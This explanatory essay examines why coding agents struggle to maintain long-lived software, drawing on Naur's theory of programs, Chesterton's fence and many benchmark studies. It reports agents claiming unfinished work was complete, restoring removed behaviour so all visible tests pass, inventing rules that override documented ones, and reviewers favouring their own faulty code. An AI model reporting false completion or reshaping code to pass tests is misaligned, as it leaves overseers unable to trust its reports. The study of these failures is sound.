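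The agents often failed even when they had the information they needed. Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts across all the models they tested, including four small ones. In 21, the agent ran the program and the output showed the problem, but the agent never fixed it. In 25, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one it had made up. Three models also tried writing a plan before starting work, but none completed more tasks that way, because they tended to stop investigating too early and then follow an incomplete plan.

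Real sessions appear to go better than this. A language model gave 87.5% of the sessions in *SWE-chat* a success rating of 50 or more. But the most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the goal fixed and meticulously corrects the agent's work. This works well for completing tasks, but the user is doing the owner's part by supplying the knowledge the agent lacks, so these sessions are poor evidence that an agent can own a system.

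### Would better specifications close the gap?

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for the view that companies should simply write better requests. Its 100 tasks are based on real jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent could question a simulated client before it started coding but not afterwards. Two of the models also attempted the tasks without asking questions and, separately, with the complete requirements from the start.

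The table compares these results with two of the earlier experiments by the share of tasks completed. The figure for Trinh and colleagues covers only software tasks and counts a task as completed if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Experiment | Model | Incomplete request only | Could ask or investigate | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
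| Li and colleagues | GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| Trinh and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5% or less | 9% | 69% |
| Trinh and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5% or less | 5% | 85% |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3% | 11% | 64% |
| Liu and colleagues | MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 11% | 28% | 81% |

Better specifications help agents a great deal. Asking questions also helped much more in the Upwork tasks than elsewhere, probably because the agents were explicitly told to clarify important details and had a client who would answer broad questions. Agents can evidently use an answer once they have it, but they are much worse at recognising, without being told, when they need to ask.

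Some failures have nothing to do with specifications. GPT-5.6 Luna failed a quarter of the Upwork tasks even with complete requirements. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of nine models, completed 67% after asking its questions. The models also misunderstood some of the client's answers. When they later had to describe the requirements that the client had fully explained, they got between 2.8% and 6.4% of them wrong.

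A bigger problem with the objection is that it doesn't explain where a complete specification would come from. Li and colleagues could give the agents complete requirements because they had records of the conversations between clients and freelancers in which those requirements had emerged. On average, about 69% of the requirements that came up after the initial request appeared in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came later, so even a thorough interview in the first week would have missed some. These were also new projects, so nobody like the attendance officer with the spreadsheet depended on them yet.

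The school office could have written a better ticket only if it had remembered the afternoon register and seen that a daily limit would affect it. Someone who had seen that would have asked for one text per absence instead. No ticket can list everything a change must leave alone, because by Hyrum's law that list would include all of the system's observable behaviour.

A short statement of purpose may be more useful than a longer list of requirements. "Parents must find out about every unexplained absence within half an hour" would have given the agent a reason to question the ticket. Liu and colleagues found some support for this. Their models met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements when told to treat the request as evidence than when told to follow it literally. This general instruction still left every leading model well short of its score with complete requirements. Written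 context can also be wrong. In 10 of the 100 failed attempts, the agent implemented the user's mistaken belief even though the project's records contradicted it.

### What a newcomer does

A newly hired engineer doesn't know about the afternoon register or the spreadsheet either, but companies usually give her small tasks, limited permissions, and a colleague who reads her changes and answers her questions. *Can AI Coding Agents Be Thrown Into the Real World?*, an opinion post, compares the way many companies deploy agents to giving a junior engineer full production access on the first day, with no onboarding.

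When a new hire asks a question, the answer often contains more than she asked for. If she asks where the log is, a colleague may tell her to speak to the attendance officer before changing it. She hears about complaints at lunch and learns who gets angry when an export is late. She also knows she is new, which is a reason to be careful with a line of code that seems pointless. Plenty of newcomers guess anyway, sometimes because they don't want to look ignorant. The experiments mostly compared agents with and without full information, so they don't show that a new hire would have done better on the same tickets.

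Much of this treatment would work for agents. A company can give an agent small tasks, limited permissions, a reviewer and the name of someone to ask. Training can also help agents ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a fairly small model for relevant questions during training, and it asked better questions and completed more tasks. The improvement carried over between software and database work, so the model had apparently learned something more general than which information is usually missing.

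The time spent answering is harder to deal with. A new hire asks a lot of questions for a few months and then remembers the answers. If a team runs 50 agent sessions a day and each one asks four questions, about the average for Claude Sonnet 4, someone has to answer 200 questions a day, many the same as yesterday's. The team will want to write each answer down once, where later sessions can find it. For the school, the note "one text per absence" would prevent this mistake, but the next person who wants to change the rule will also need to know why it is there.

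## Why the system is the way it is

A slightly longer note could explain the school's rule of one text per absence. But the computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that nobody can write down an essential part of what programmers know about a program.

### Naur's argument

A program has to match some activity in the world, such as paying sellers or reporting absent children. The activity changes, so people have to keep changing the program, and to do this well they need what Naur calls a theory of the program. He takes the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a person has a theory of an activity if she can do it and can also explain it, justify how she does it and answer questions about it. She must also know how any general laws apply to particular cases. Someone who has Newton's theory of mechanics, for example, can see that force equals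 mass times acceleration for both a pendulum and a planet.

Naur names three things that a programmer with the theory can do and someone with only the documents can't. She can explain how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world. She can say why each part is the way it is. When somebody asks for a change, she can see which of the program's existing facilities it resembles, and therefore where it belongs.

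The argument depends mostly on this last ability. Naur holds that nobody can write rules for recognising such similarities, just as nobody can write rules for recognising a face, a tune or the taste of a wine. If he is right, no document can convey the ability, and a newcomer has to learn it by doing the work alongside people who already have the theory.

His main example is a compiler. Group A had written it, and group B wanted to extend it for a slightly larger programming language. Group B had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and group A's advice. In several major cases, group B proposed additions that would have destroyed the compiler's simple structure, and group A immediately saw how to do the same job with existing facilities that the documentation discussed at length. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. After about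 ten years, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. A dead program may keep running and producing useful results. Its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Naur considers it strictly impossible to revive a program from its documents alone. He expects any revival to be expensive and to produce a theory that doesn't quite fit the code, so he would rather let the new team discard the code and solve the problem from scratch.

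His evidence is two cases that he saw himself or heard about from people involved, and the compiler case supports a weaker claim than he draws from it. Group B had the relevant passages but didn't see that they applied to its problem, a mistake that better readers might make less often.

The argument about similarity is also somewhat weaker than it was in 1985. Software now learns to recognise faces and tunes from examples, without anyone writing down the criteria. So even if no set of rules can capture a theory, a trained model might still acquire one. Naur thought that only a programmer had the necessary knowledge of the world. Few people would have questioned that then, but it is now open to doubt.

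However, his account of revival fits coding agents uncomfortably well, because an agent remembers nothing from earlier sessions and has to try to rebuild the theory from documents each time. According to *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026), Naur's view implies that the model cannot learn the theory, so the programmer has to hold all of it. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) instead argues, against Naur, that the theory must now be kept outside anyone's mind, mainly in code, where people can inspect, run and verify it.

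The payout job partly supports both. A test that simulates the bank's fault would record the reason for the delay in the code, but someone who already knew the reason would have to write the test.

### Chesterton's fence

Engineers have a rule that code they can't explain should stay until they know what it is for. The rule comes from the English writer G. K. Chesterton. In 1929 he imagined a reformer who sees no use for a fence across a road and wants to clear it away. A wiser colleague refuses to allow this until the reformer can say what the fence is for. The delay in the payout job is code of this kind, and following the rule would have prevented about 200 double payments.

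Requiring an explanation before deleting code is a good default for agents, which can delete a line in seconds and then pass every test. But some old code no longer has a purpose. Suppose a clinic's reminder service strips the accents from patients' names because the company that used to deliver its texts garbled them. The clinic changed supplier four years ago, but Zoë still gets messages addressed to Zoe. Other code never had a purpose, because a developer copied it along with the lines around it. A team that demands an explanation before every deletion will keep all of this code, which will make later changes harder.

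The original reason may not be the only one that matters. By Hyrum's law, something else may now rely on the plain names, perhaps a label printer at the front desk. An engineer who fully understands why the fence was built could then still cause trouble by removing it.

An agent asked to explain a 30-second delay will usually come up with something plausible, such as avoiding too much load on the bank. That satisfies the rule as usually stated, so the team should ask for an explanation it can check. If the explanation is that the delay prevents double payments, the marketplace could test it by sending one cent to its own account a dozen times and repeating each instruction after five seconds. Most of the repeats should arrive as second payments. If none do, the bank has probably fixed its fault. This test is worth the trouble for a payment job, but a scream test is enough for the code that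 strips accents, which anyone could restore in a minute.

### Where the reasons are kept

The table lists the places where the history of a system may survive.

| Place | What it may contain | Can an agent reach it? | Common problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and comments | What the program does, and sometimes why | Yes | The reason is missing |
| Commit history | Each change, its date and a short message | Usually | Messages like "fix retries" |
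| Design documents and wikis | The intended design and the rejected alternatives | If its account has access | Out of date, or in conflict with another page |
| Incident reports | What failed and what the team did about it | If its account has access | No link to the line of code |
| Chat, email and tickets | The discussion at the time | Sometimes | Buried, contradictory or deleted |
| People's heads | Everything else | Only by asking | People leave or misremember |

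How much the commit history contains depends on the people who wrote it. *CommitDistill* (2026) describes a tool that extracts reusable knowledge from commit messages. On its measure of yield, the database Redis scored 329.5 and the web framework Flask scored 8.0. The paper attributes this difference to how the maintainers write their messages. It also points out that many coding assistants and automatic reviewers don't search the commit history.

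Agents now write part of this history as well as read it. They may put a whole session's work into one commit, which makes it harder for the next reader to find a particular decision. *AtomicCommitBench* (2026) raises the possibility that this degrades the work of later agents, but didn't test it. The reasoning behind the change may also be lost. In *Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle*, Guo (2026) describes how the constraints an agent discovered and the approaches it rejected disappear with the session transcript. Guo makes a tool that links transcripts to commits, so he has a stake in the problem, but his account matches how agents work.

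Written sources also become inconsistent with each other over time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives examples from its author's own systems, including a README with three different counts of the skills in one library. A careful reader would notice that at least two of the counts must be wrong, but would find it much harder to notice when a single, confidently written page describes a system that no longer exists.

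An agent may also have access to the right document and never open it. *PRAXIS* (2026) is about tacit knowledge, which people use in their work without having written it down. It argues that an agent without this knowledge doesn't realise anything is missing, so a searchable archive won't help. The *PRAXIS* system instead attaches each piece of knowledge to the code it concerns and shows it to the agent on reaching that code. On programming tasks in specialised domains, the system raised the share of tasks solved at the first attempt by 16.7%, in relative terms, over the best competing method. In the payout job, a note about the bank's list would appear whenever an agent opened the retry code, even if the ticket was about speed.

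### An outdated wiki at Amazon

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in Fortune (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). During one of them, shoppers couldn't check out, open their accounts or see prices for six hours.

Amazon said in a statement that, in one of the incidents, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The statement doesn't describe the page, the advice or what the engineer did. It also doesn't identify the incident, so the six-hour failure may have had another cause.

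The dispute is about how much AI contributed to the other incidents. The Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document for a meeting about the outages. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter, but somebody deleted that reference before the meeting. CNBC reported a note in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president for the site's underlying systems, acknowledged that best practices and safeguards for generative AI were not fully established and announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

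Amazon replies that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. It calls the meeting a routine review, denies introducing new approval requirements, and says the Financial Times corrected some of its initial claims.

Parts of both accounts can be true. A draft can list AI-assisted changes as a factor without establishing what caused each outage, and "AI-assisted" could cover bad advice as well as bad code. Amazon sells AI tools, so it has an interest in counting AI-caused outages narrowly. Some retellings go further than either account. *Using AI agents in long-lived software projects*, a developer's blog post, states as fact that AI-generated code caused production failures at Amazon, which the company denies.

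Amazon also maintains that the cause of the wiki incident was "unrelated to AI", because its systems let one team's error have a broader impact than it should have. That may explain why the damage spread, but not why the engineer made the mistake. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* blames language models, which it describes as predicting text without understanding the world. The published facts don't establish that, since a person reading the same page might have drawn the same conclusion. But an AI tool can make such a mistake more likely, because its short answer may leave out warning signs that an engineer might notice on the page itself, such as that nobody has edited it for four years or that it mentions a retired server.

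### Does it help to supply the context?

Instruction files such as AGENTS.md are the simplest way to pass on what a team knows. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested them with four combinations of agent and model, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2. The agents attempted 300 tasks from popular Python projects and 138 from lesser-known projects whose developers had written their own instruction files. Each agent worked without a file, with an agent-generated file, and, in the lesser-known projects, with the developers' file.

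Generated files reduced the success rate by 0.5% on average in the popular projects and by 2% in the others, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038). Generated files increased costs by 20% to 23%, and the developers' files by up to 19%.

The files did change how the agents worked. Agents used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise, and they ran more tests and read more code. But overviews of the codebase didn't help them find the relevant files sooner. This supports Sourcegraph's claim about such overviews, and the evidence comes from a source that, unlike Sourcegraph, doesn't sell code search.

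*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested different ways of giving agents context. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 worked on up to 17 real tasks from three projects. They attempted each task three times under each of three conditions: no context, the full instruction file, or a set of wiki pages they could open when needed. Claude passed 53.3% of its attempts without context and 55.6% with either the file or the wiki. Codex passed 58.8% without context, 56.9% with the file and 52.9% with the wiki. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect, since it would have missed a true difference of 30 percentage points 43% of the time.

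Khatri also examined the attempts that nearly passed and concluded that the agents lacked skill rather than knowledge. In one, the task was to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that waited for a failure and then tried again. The clearest benefit came from a warning in one project's file that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude ran the full suite 3.67 times per attempt without context, 2.44 times with the file and 1.67 times with the wiki, and finished about 24% sooner with either. These results come from five tasks and an analysis that Khatri hadn't planned in advance. According to Khatri, an earlier study by Lulla and colleagues also found that instruction files saved time and output, but it didn't measure whether the work was correct.

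These results are discouraging for anyone who expects a file to turn an agent into an owner, but we can learn little from the experiments about historical reasons. Gloaguen and colleagues removed the commit history and used a language model to rewrite the task descriptions in their lesser-known projects to be detailed and precise. An agent with a complete specification has less need to know why the code is the way it is. Tests based on a past change also can't detect when an agent removes a safeguard that they don't cover. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026) is closer to the payout job because its tasks depend on a fact that the agent can't infer from the code and can find only in its memory of earlier sessions.

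Memory systems try to preserve such facts automatically by storing notes on an agent's past work and retrieving them for later tasks. In *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code, running the DeepSeek-V4-Flash model, worked through a project's earlier tasks in chronological order while a memory system took notes. The agent then attempted a later task from the same project with those notes.

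On 133 tasks that the agent usually failed without memory, its success rate rose from 35.3% without notes to 42.6% with the best of five memory systems, when that system had a long history of mixed work on the project to draw on. One of the five brought no improvement. On 50 tasks that the agent usually solved, the average fell from 94.0% to 93.3%, a difference well within the variation between runs. But when Chen and colleagues examined 76 tasks that the agent had solved every time without memory, they found 115 failed attempts in which a note had visibly misled the agent.

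Most often, the agent applied an old solution to the wrong component, even after it had found the right files. In other cases the old solution rested on assumptions that no longer held, or the agent changed more than the task required. Sometimes it kept following a note after the evidence had shown the note to be wrong. A human owner can make all these mistakes too, as when an experienced engineer assumes a problem is the same as last year's and stops looking.

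The form of the memory seems to matter. *REM* (2026) compared several kinds on 99 bug fixes. A document describing an earlier solution phase by phase did better than every existing memory system tested, though most of the alternatives were run only once. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) tried a simpler intervention, reminding an agent based on a small Gemma 4 model of its last finding, and found no measurable effect.

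An agent can also search the project's history instead of notes on its past sessions. In *Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave an agent a searchable record of the 7,000 commits before each bug report, and summaries of the 200 most frequently edited files. Its first five guesses then included every file that needed changing in 76.5% of 500 tasks, up from 71.6%. But on the 46 tasks from projects with short histories, the rate fell from 67.4% to 54.3%, probably because the record contained little that was relevant.

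The table compares results with and without added context in three of these experiments.

| Experiment | Added context | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri, Claude Code | Instruction file | Attempts passed | 53.3% | 55.6% |
| Khatri, Codex | Instruction file | Attempts passed | 58.8% | 56.9% |
| Chen and colleagues, difficult tasks | Best memory system | Tasks solved | 35.3% | 42.6% |
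| Chen and colleagues, easier tasks | Average of five memory systems | Tasks solved | 94.0% | 93.3% |
| Wang and colleagues, all projects | Commit history | All files found | 71.6% | 76.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, short histories | Commit history | All files found | 67.4% | 54.3% |

Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and measured only whether the agent found the right files. Newer agents may need less help finding them. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, memory rarely helped the agent find more of the right files, but it did help the agent choose the right lines and change them correctly.

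### What experienced developers know

A METR trial gives a different kind of evidence because its participants already had the knowledge that agents lack. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes the trial's 16 developers, who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and for nearly every task a virtual coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

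Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster.

Becker and colleagues considered 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was that the AI didn't use important tacit knowledge or context about the project, as developers reported. Another was the developers' familiarity with the code, since AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. Naur would predict this, because a developer who has the theory of the program can go straight to the right place in the code, and may lose time explaining the theory to a tool that doesn't have it.

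But Becker and colleagues call this part of their analysis speculative, and the reports about tacit knowledge came from people who had misjudged the tools' effect on their own speed by about 40 percentage points. The projects' size and the tools' unreliability may explain as much of the slowdown as tacit knowledge does.

Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and got quite different results. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out AI having no effect.

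METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Lower pay may also have discouraged people, and those who ran several agents at once had trouble reporting how long a task took.

The returning developers' projects had probably not become much better documented within a year. If the change is real, better tools can save time even when much of the knowledge remains unwritten, so the 2025 slowdown is poor evidence of a lasting barrier. However, both trials measured developers who knew their projects and could correct the AI's work, so neither shows what would happen to the projects if those developers left.

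### Reading the whole history

Defenders of agents have a good reply to Naur. An agent can search years of commits, tickets and incident reports in an afternoon, while a new hire may need months to learn a fraction of what they contain. Naur warned that building a theory to fit existing code is difficult, frustrating and time-consuming, but an agent doesn't get frustrated, and running it for longer costs little. If everyone who wrote a service has left, a human team would have to try to rebuild the theory from the same records, only more slowly. In that case the agent might well come closer to the original theory.

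With the payout job, for example, an agent could look up the date of the commit that added the delay, search that month's email and tickets for the job's name, and find the finance team's messages about sellers who had been paid twice. Few engineers with a ticket to speed up the job would spend a day on this search, but an agent might need only ten minutes, if the company had kept the email and given the agent access to it, and if something prompted the agent to look.

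The experiments support the reply only in part. Chen and colleagues tried giving the agent the full record of its earlier work instead of notes. It needed about a third fewer steps, apparently because the record contained failed attempts and test results missing from the notes. But it solved 39.6% of the difficult tasks, compared with 42.6% for the best notes, and had to process about six times as much text as without memory. Chen and colleagues also limited the record to at most 35 earlier tasks, partly to avoid overfilling the context window. An agent working with a whole company's history has to rely on searches, and Guo found that a single search rarely returned enough to answer real developers' questions. The results scored between 0.07 and 0.20 for sufficiency.

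Access to the right documents doesn't guarantee good use of them, either. Group B had them but didn't apply them, like the agents that made up their own rules in Liu and colleagues' experiment. This suggests that Naur identified a real difficulty but was wrong to treat it as a limit on what documents can contain.

A company could test an agent on its own system using Naur's requirement that someone who has the theory can explain why each part is there. The team would choose twenty unusual features whose reasons it still remembers and ask the agent to explain each one from the records, with references. An agent that correctly explains fifteen and reports that it found nothing on the other five has recovered much of the theory. If it invents reasons for those five, the team can catch this only while someone who knows the real reasons still works there, which is also the time to write those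 reasons down.

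## What a change may break

An engineer who knows why the payout job waits 30 seconds can predict the effect of removing the wait. Most changes have effects that are harder to predict, so an owner has to estimate their regression risk, which is the chance of a regression multiplied by the harm it would do.

A change that is less likely to fail can still have the larger expected loss. Suppose that deleting the clinic's code for stripping accents has a one-in-five chance of breaking label printing, which would cost $50 of somebody's time, so the expected loss is $10. A change to the payout job has a one-in-fifty chance of causing 200 double payments of $300 each, and the marketplace would recover half of the money. This change is a tenth as likely to fail, but its expected loss is $600 (2% of the $30,000 not recovered), and the harm grows with each night that the error goes unnoticed.

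Tests measure only how likely a change is to break something. A failed test counts the same whether the change broke a label or a payment, so the owner has to estimate the harm from what she knows about the people who depend on the system.

Single-task benchmarks also understate the chance that a change will break something, because each task starts from code that human developers wrote, so a mistake that the tests missed in one task can't affect the next. Some of these benchmarks do little to check that existing behaviour still works. Nearly all tasks in SWE-bench Verified include tests of existing behaviour, but Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, report such tests for only 49.1% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a similar benchmark with larger changes.

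### Twenty requests in a row

Cuadron and Gupta, two researchers at Amazon, built a benchmark in which an agent's mistakes stay in the code for later requests. It has 280 chains, which are sequences of 20 requests drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request is based on a change the projects' developers made and the tests they added for it. A language model wrote the instructions from those tests without seeing the developers' solution, and models from three families had to agree that the instructions were sufficient. The developers' own changes pass all the tests, which the agents never see.

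An agent receives a request, edits the code, runs whatever checks it chooses and submits the work when it considers it done. The benchmark then runs the hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones. If the request's own tests fail, the result counts as a silent miss, because the agent has reported unfinished work as done. If a test that passed before the change now fails, it counts as a regression. The agent doesn't learn of either failure. It handles the next request in a new conversation, with no memory of the previous ones, starting from the code as it left it.

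Ten models attempted every chain eight times. On average, the agents completed 51% of the chains, meaning that the code passed every hidden test after the last request. About 40% of attempts met a stricter measure, which also requires each request to pass at its own step and nothing to break along the way.

| Agent | Requests completed inside chains | Chains completed | Chains without a fault at any step | Chains with a regression |
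|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.0% | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.8% | 61.6% | 50.5% | 28.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.2% | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73.2% | 51.5% | 38.2% | 40.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 73.0% | 51.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 73.9% | 51.1% | 40.9% | 30.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.2% | 50.3% | 37.6% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.8% | 45.2% | 33.3% | 42.2% |
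| Kimi K3 | 68.8% | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.2% | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% |

The last column includes regressions that the agent later repaired. In more than a fifth of its attempts, even the best agent broke something that had worked before.

The first column is easy to confuse with another figure from the study. When the agents received requests one at a time, they completed 95% on average, compared with 66% to 84% inside the chains. Most of that difference comes from faults left by earlier requests. A request in a chain doesn't count as complete while a test from an earlier request is still failing, so one fault can make many later requests count as incomplete. Over all ten agents, 73% of the requests in the chains ended with every test passing. Another 18% added no new fault but left an old one in place, and about 9% introduced a new one.

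### How small failure rates add up

In a chain of requests with no faults so far, an agent had a 3% to 6% chance of introducing one at each request, depending on the model. If this chance, h, stays constant, the share of chains still free of faults after n requests is (1 − h)ⁿ. After 20 requests, that share is 0.97²⁰ ≈ 54% if h is 3%, and 0.94²⁰ ≈ 29% if h is 6%.

These results are close to the strict scores in the table, which run from 27.5% to 55.8%. When Cuadron and Gupta did the same calculation with each model's exact rate, the predictions were only 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points too high. So agents don't have to collapse suddenly late in the chain to score this low. An agent that gets 19 out of 20 requests right will complete little more than a third of such chains without a fault.

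Real systems receive far more than 20 changes. A team that merges ten a week makes about 500 in a year, and for a 90% chance of a year without faults, its failure rate would have to be about one in 4,700. Human teams don't achieve this either. In the pull requests that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed, 2.3% of human changes needed a fix within 30 days. At that rate, about 63% of 20-change sequences would need no fixes. Needing a fix is different from failing a hidden test, so this doesn't show how people would do on the chains, but it does show why owners need ways to find and repair faults as well as avoid them.

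Only 27% of the tests that failed at some point in a chain passed again, usually one or two requests later. The agents' repairs explain why they completed 51% of the chains but only 40% without a fault.

The formula also treats every request as equally dangerous, but some were more dangerous than others. On their first attempts, all ten models completed 46 of the chains and none completed another 44. If the models had failed independently, fewer than one chain would have fallen into either group. When two models failed in the same chain, they first failed at the same request in 44.6% of cases, compared with an expected 5.4%. An owner who could recognise the dangerous requests in advance could give them more attention. But having a second model repeat the work and comparing the results adds little safety if both models tend to fail in the same place.

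### Agent code, human code and unchecked code

Agents may score low because they write messy code, which makes each later request harder. Cuadron and Gupta tested this by giving agents the same request on two versions of a project. The developers had written one version. The agent had written the other, making several attempts at a step when needed to pass, so both versions passed all the hidden tests up to that point.

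Across eleven models, the success rate on the next request ranged from 3.6 points lower on agent code than on human code to 0.8 points higher, with an average of one point lower. By this measure, agent code that has passed a thorough check is nearly as good to build on as human code.

However, the comparison includes only projects where the agent built a passing version, which excluded 40 to 64 of the 140 projects, depending on the model. The excluded projects were probably harder, and the agent's code for them might also have been a worse foundation for later changes.

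Unreported failures did much more damage. In a separate experiment with five models, Cuadron and Gupta took requests that the agents had wrongly reported as done and issued the next request as if the earlier one had been completed. The next request's own tests failed in 22% to 30% of cases, compared with 4% to 17% after a request that had passed.

Part of this gap arises because difficult requests tend to occur together. To separate this effect from that of the agents' earlier mistakes, three of the models attempted the same requests again on the developers' correct code. Claude Fable 5 failed 13.1% of the requests on that code and 21.8% on its own code after a miss, a difference that could be due to chance. The failure rates were 13.5% and 28.5% for GPT-6 Astra, and 5.6% and 25.0% for Kimi K3. These figures exclude tests that were already failing, so they count only new mistakes.

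A likely reason is that an agent learns how a system works by reading its code. If the code contains an undiscovered mistake, the agent has no reason to treat it differently from the rest, and may copy it or write new code that fits it. In the payout job, for instance, an agent asked for a monthly earnings report might add up every payment in the database, including the double ones.

### How agents undo their own work

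About 44% of the chains' first faults included a regression, and 85% of these regressions broke a test from an earlier request in the same chain. The agent had built the broken behaviour itself, in a conversation it could no longer see. In 38.5% of the first faults, every test of the new request passed and only older behaviour broke, so a person who tried only the new feature would have accepted the work.

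Cuadron and Gupta trace one example in cleo, a library for building command-line programs. Request 8 added three decorators, labels that a programmer puts above a function to turn it into a command. Two of them described a command's inputs, but either could also register the command when used alone. GPT-5.6 Sol built this correctly. Request 9 asked for a way to stack all three on one function and didn't mention using them alone.

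In its new conversation, the agent read the existing code and noted that each decorator registered a command by itself. It searched the history for behaviour to preserve, found that the last commit had added the decorators, and concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It then rewrote two of them so that they did nothing when used alone. All 41 tests it could see for that part of the library passed, and it reported the work as complete. Two hidden tests from request 8 failed and kept failing for the rest of the chain.

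The agent followed something like Chesterton's rule but still removed the fence, because it took the fence's age as evidence that nobody needed it. Five other models passed request 9 on their first attempts. Three others made the same tests fail, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in all eight of its attempts.

In a second example, Claude Fable 5 had to add a function for printing lists to a library called lkml. Two visible tests failed because they still expected a colon that an earlier request had removed. The agent correctly found that the failures predated its change and were outside its task. But it then put the colon back so that all 87 tests would pass, which undid the work of two earlier requests. The problem was partly due to the benchmark, which hid the updated tests from the agent. In a real project, the developers would normally have updated the old tests when they removed the colon.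 Real projects do have some outdated tests, though, and an agent can go wrong by trusting them, as an engineer can by trusting an outdated wiki.

### Agents as reviewers of agents

One remedy is to have a second agent check the first one's work. Cuadron and Gupta collected 109 faulty submissions from each of the ten models and paired each with a correct solution to the same request by the same model. Every model then reviewed all 2,180 items without knowing which model had written them, and could write and run tests before deciding.

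On average, the models judged 53% of the items correctly, only slightly better than guessing. The four Claude models, the two GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted nearly everything, including 77% to 95% of the faulty code. The three GPT models caught more of the faults but also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

Claude Opus 5.5 was the best reviewer. It rejected 23% of the faulty submissions and 7.8% of the correct ones. Suppose it reviewed 1,000 submissions from agents like these, of which 86 contained a new fault (the overall rate in the chains). It would catch about 20 of the 86 and miss about 66. It would also reject about 71 correct submissions, so more than three-quarters of its objections would be false alarms.

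These were hard cases, because whoever wrote each faulty submission had already considered it finished. An agent would probably do better at catching careless mistakes. It might also do better if it could read the project's past discussions or an owner's explanation of the change's purpose. The experiment included no human reviewers, so it doesn't show whether they would have caught more.

Several models also accepted their own faulty submissions more often than other models'. The GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own and 37% to 52% of others'. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of others'. One explanation is that a model misreads the instructions the same way when it reviews as when it writes. A company that uses an agent as a reviewer should therefore choose a different model from the one that wrote the change, but it shouldn't expect a large gain from that alone.

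### What one message recovers

Agents do better when they are told that they have failed. Cuadron and Gupta repeated the chains, but this time they alerted the agent whenever one of the first 19 requests left a hidden test failing. They told it only that verification had failed, not what was wrong, and gave it one attempt to repair the work in a new conversation.

Average completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gain was 22 points for GLM-5.3 but 1 point for GPT-5.6 Sol, and for three of the ten models it was small enough to be due to chance. The share of newly failing tests that passed again after the next step ranged across models from 8% to 30% without the message and from 28% to 60% with it.

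The repairs also broke things. The share of chains with a regression rose by 3 to 9 points, probably because the new conversation had to work out what the code did before mending it. But where a repair succeeded, the damage to later work largely disappeared. In the earlier experiment with five models, the next request failed about as rarely on repaired code as on code that had passed the first time. (The mistakes that agents manage to repair may also be the less harmful ones.)

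Claude Opus 5.5 repaired more of its failures when it was told which tests had failed than when it was told only that something was wrong. It repaired 44.5% after one message that identified the failing tests, compared with 16.8% after one message that didn't identify them and 28.8% after up to four such messages.

An owner can use a check that occasionally raises a false alarm, as long as it catches real faults. In another set of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each worked on 100 chains under a supervisor that sometimes rejected correct work. Completion fell by at most 2 points when the supervisor rejected one correct submission in ten, but most of the benefit was lost when it rejected half.

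Cuadron and Gupta estimate that running the hidden tests cost about a tenth of a cent per check. Writing tests costs more, but the projects' developers had already written these.

### How far these results reach

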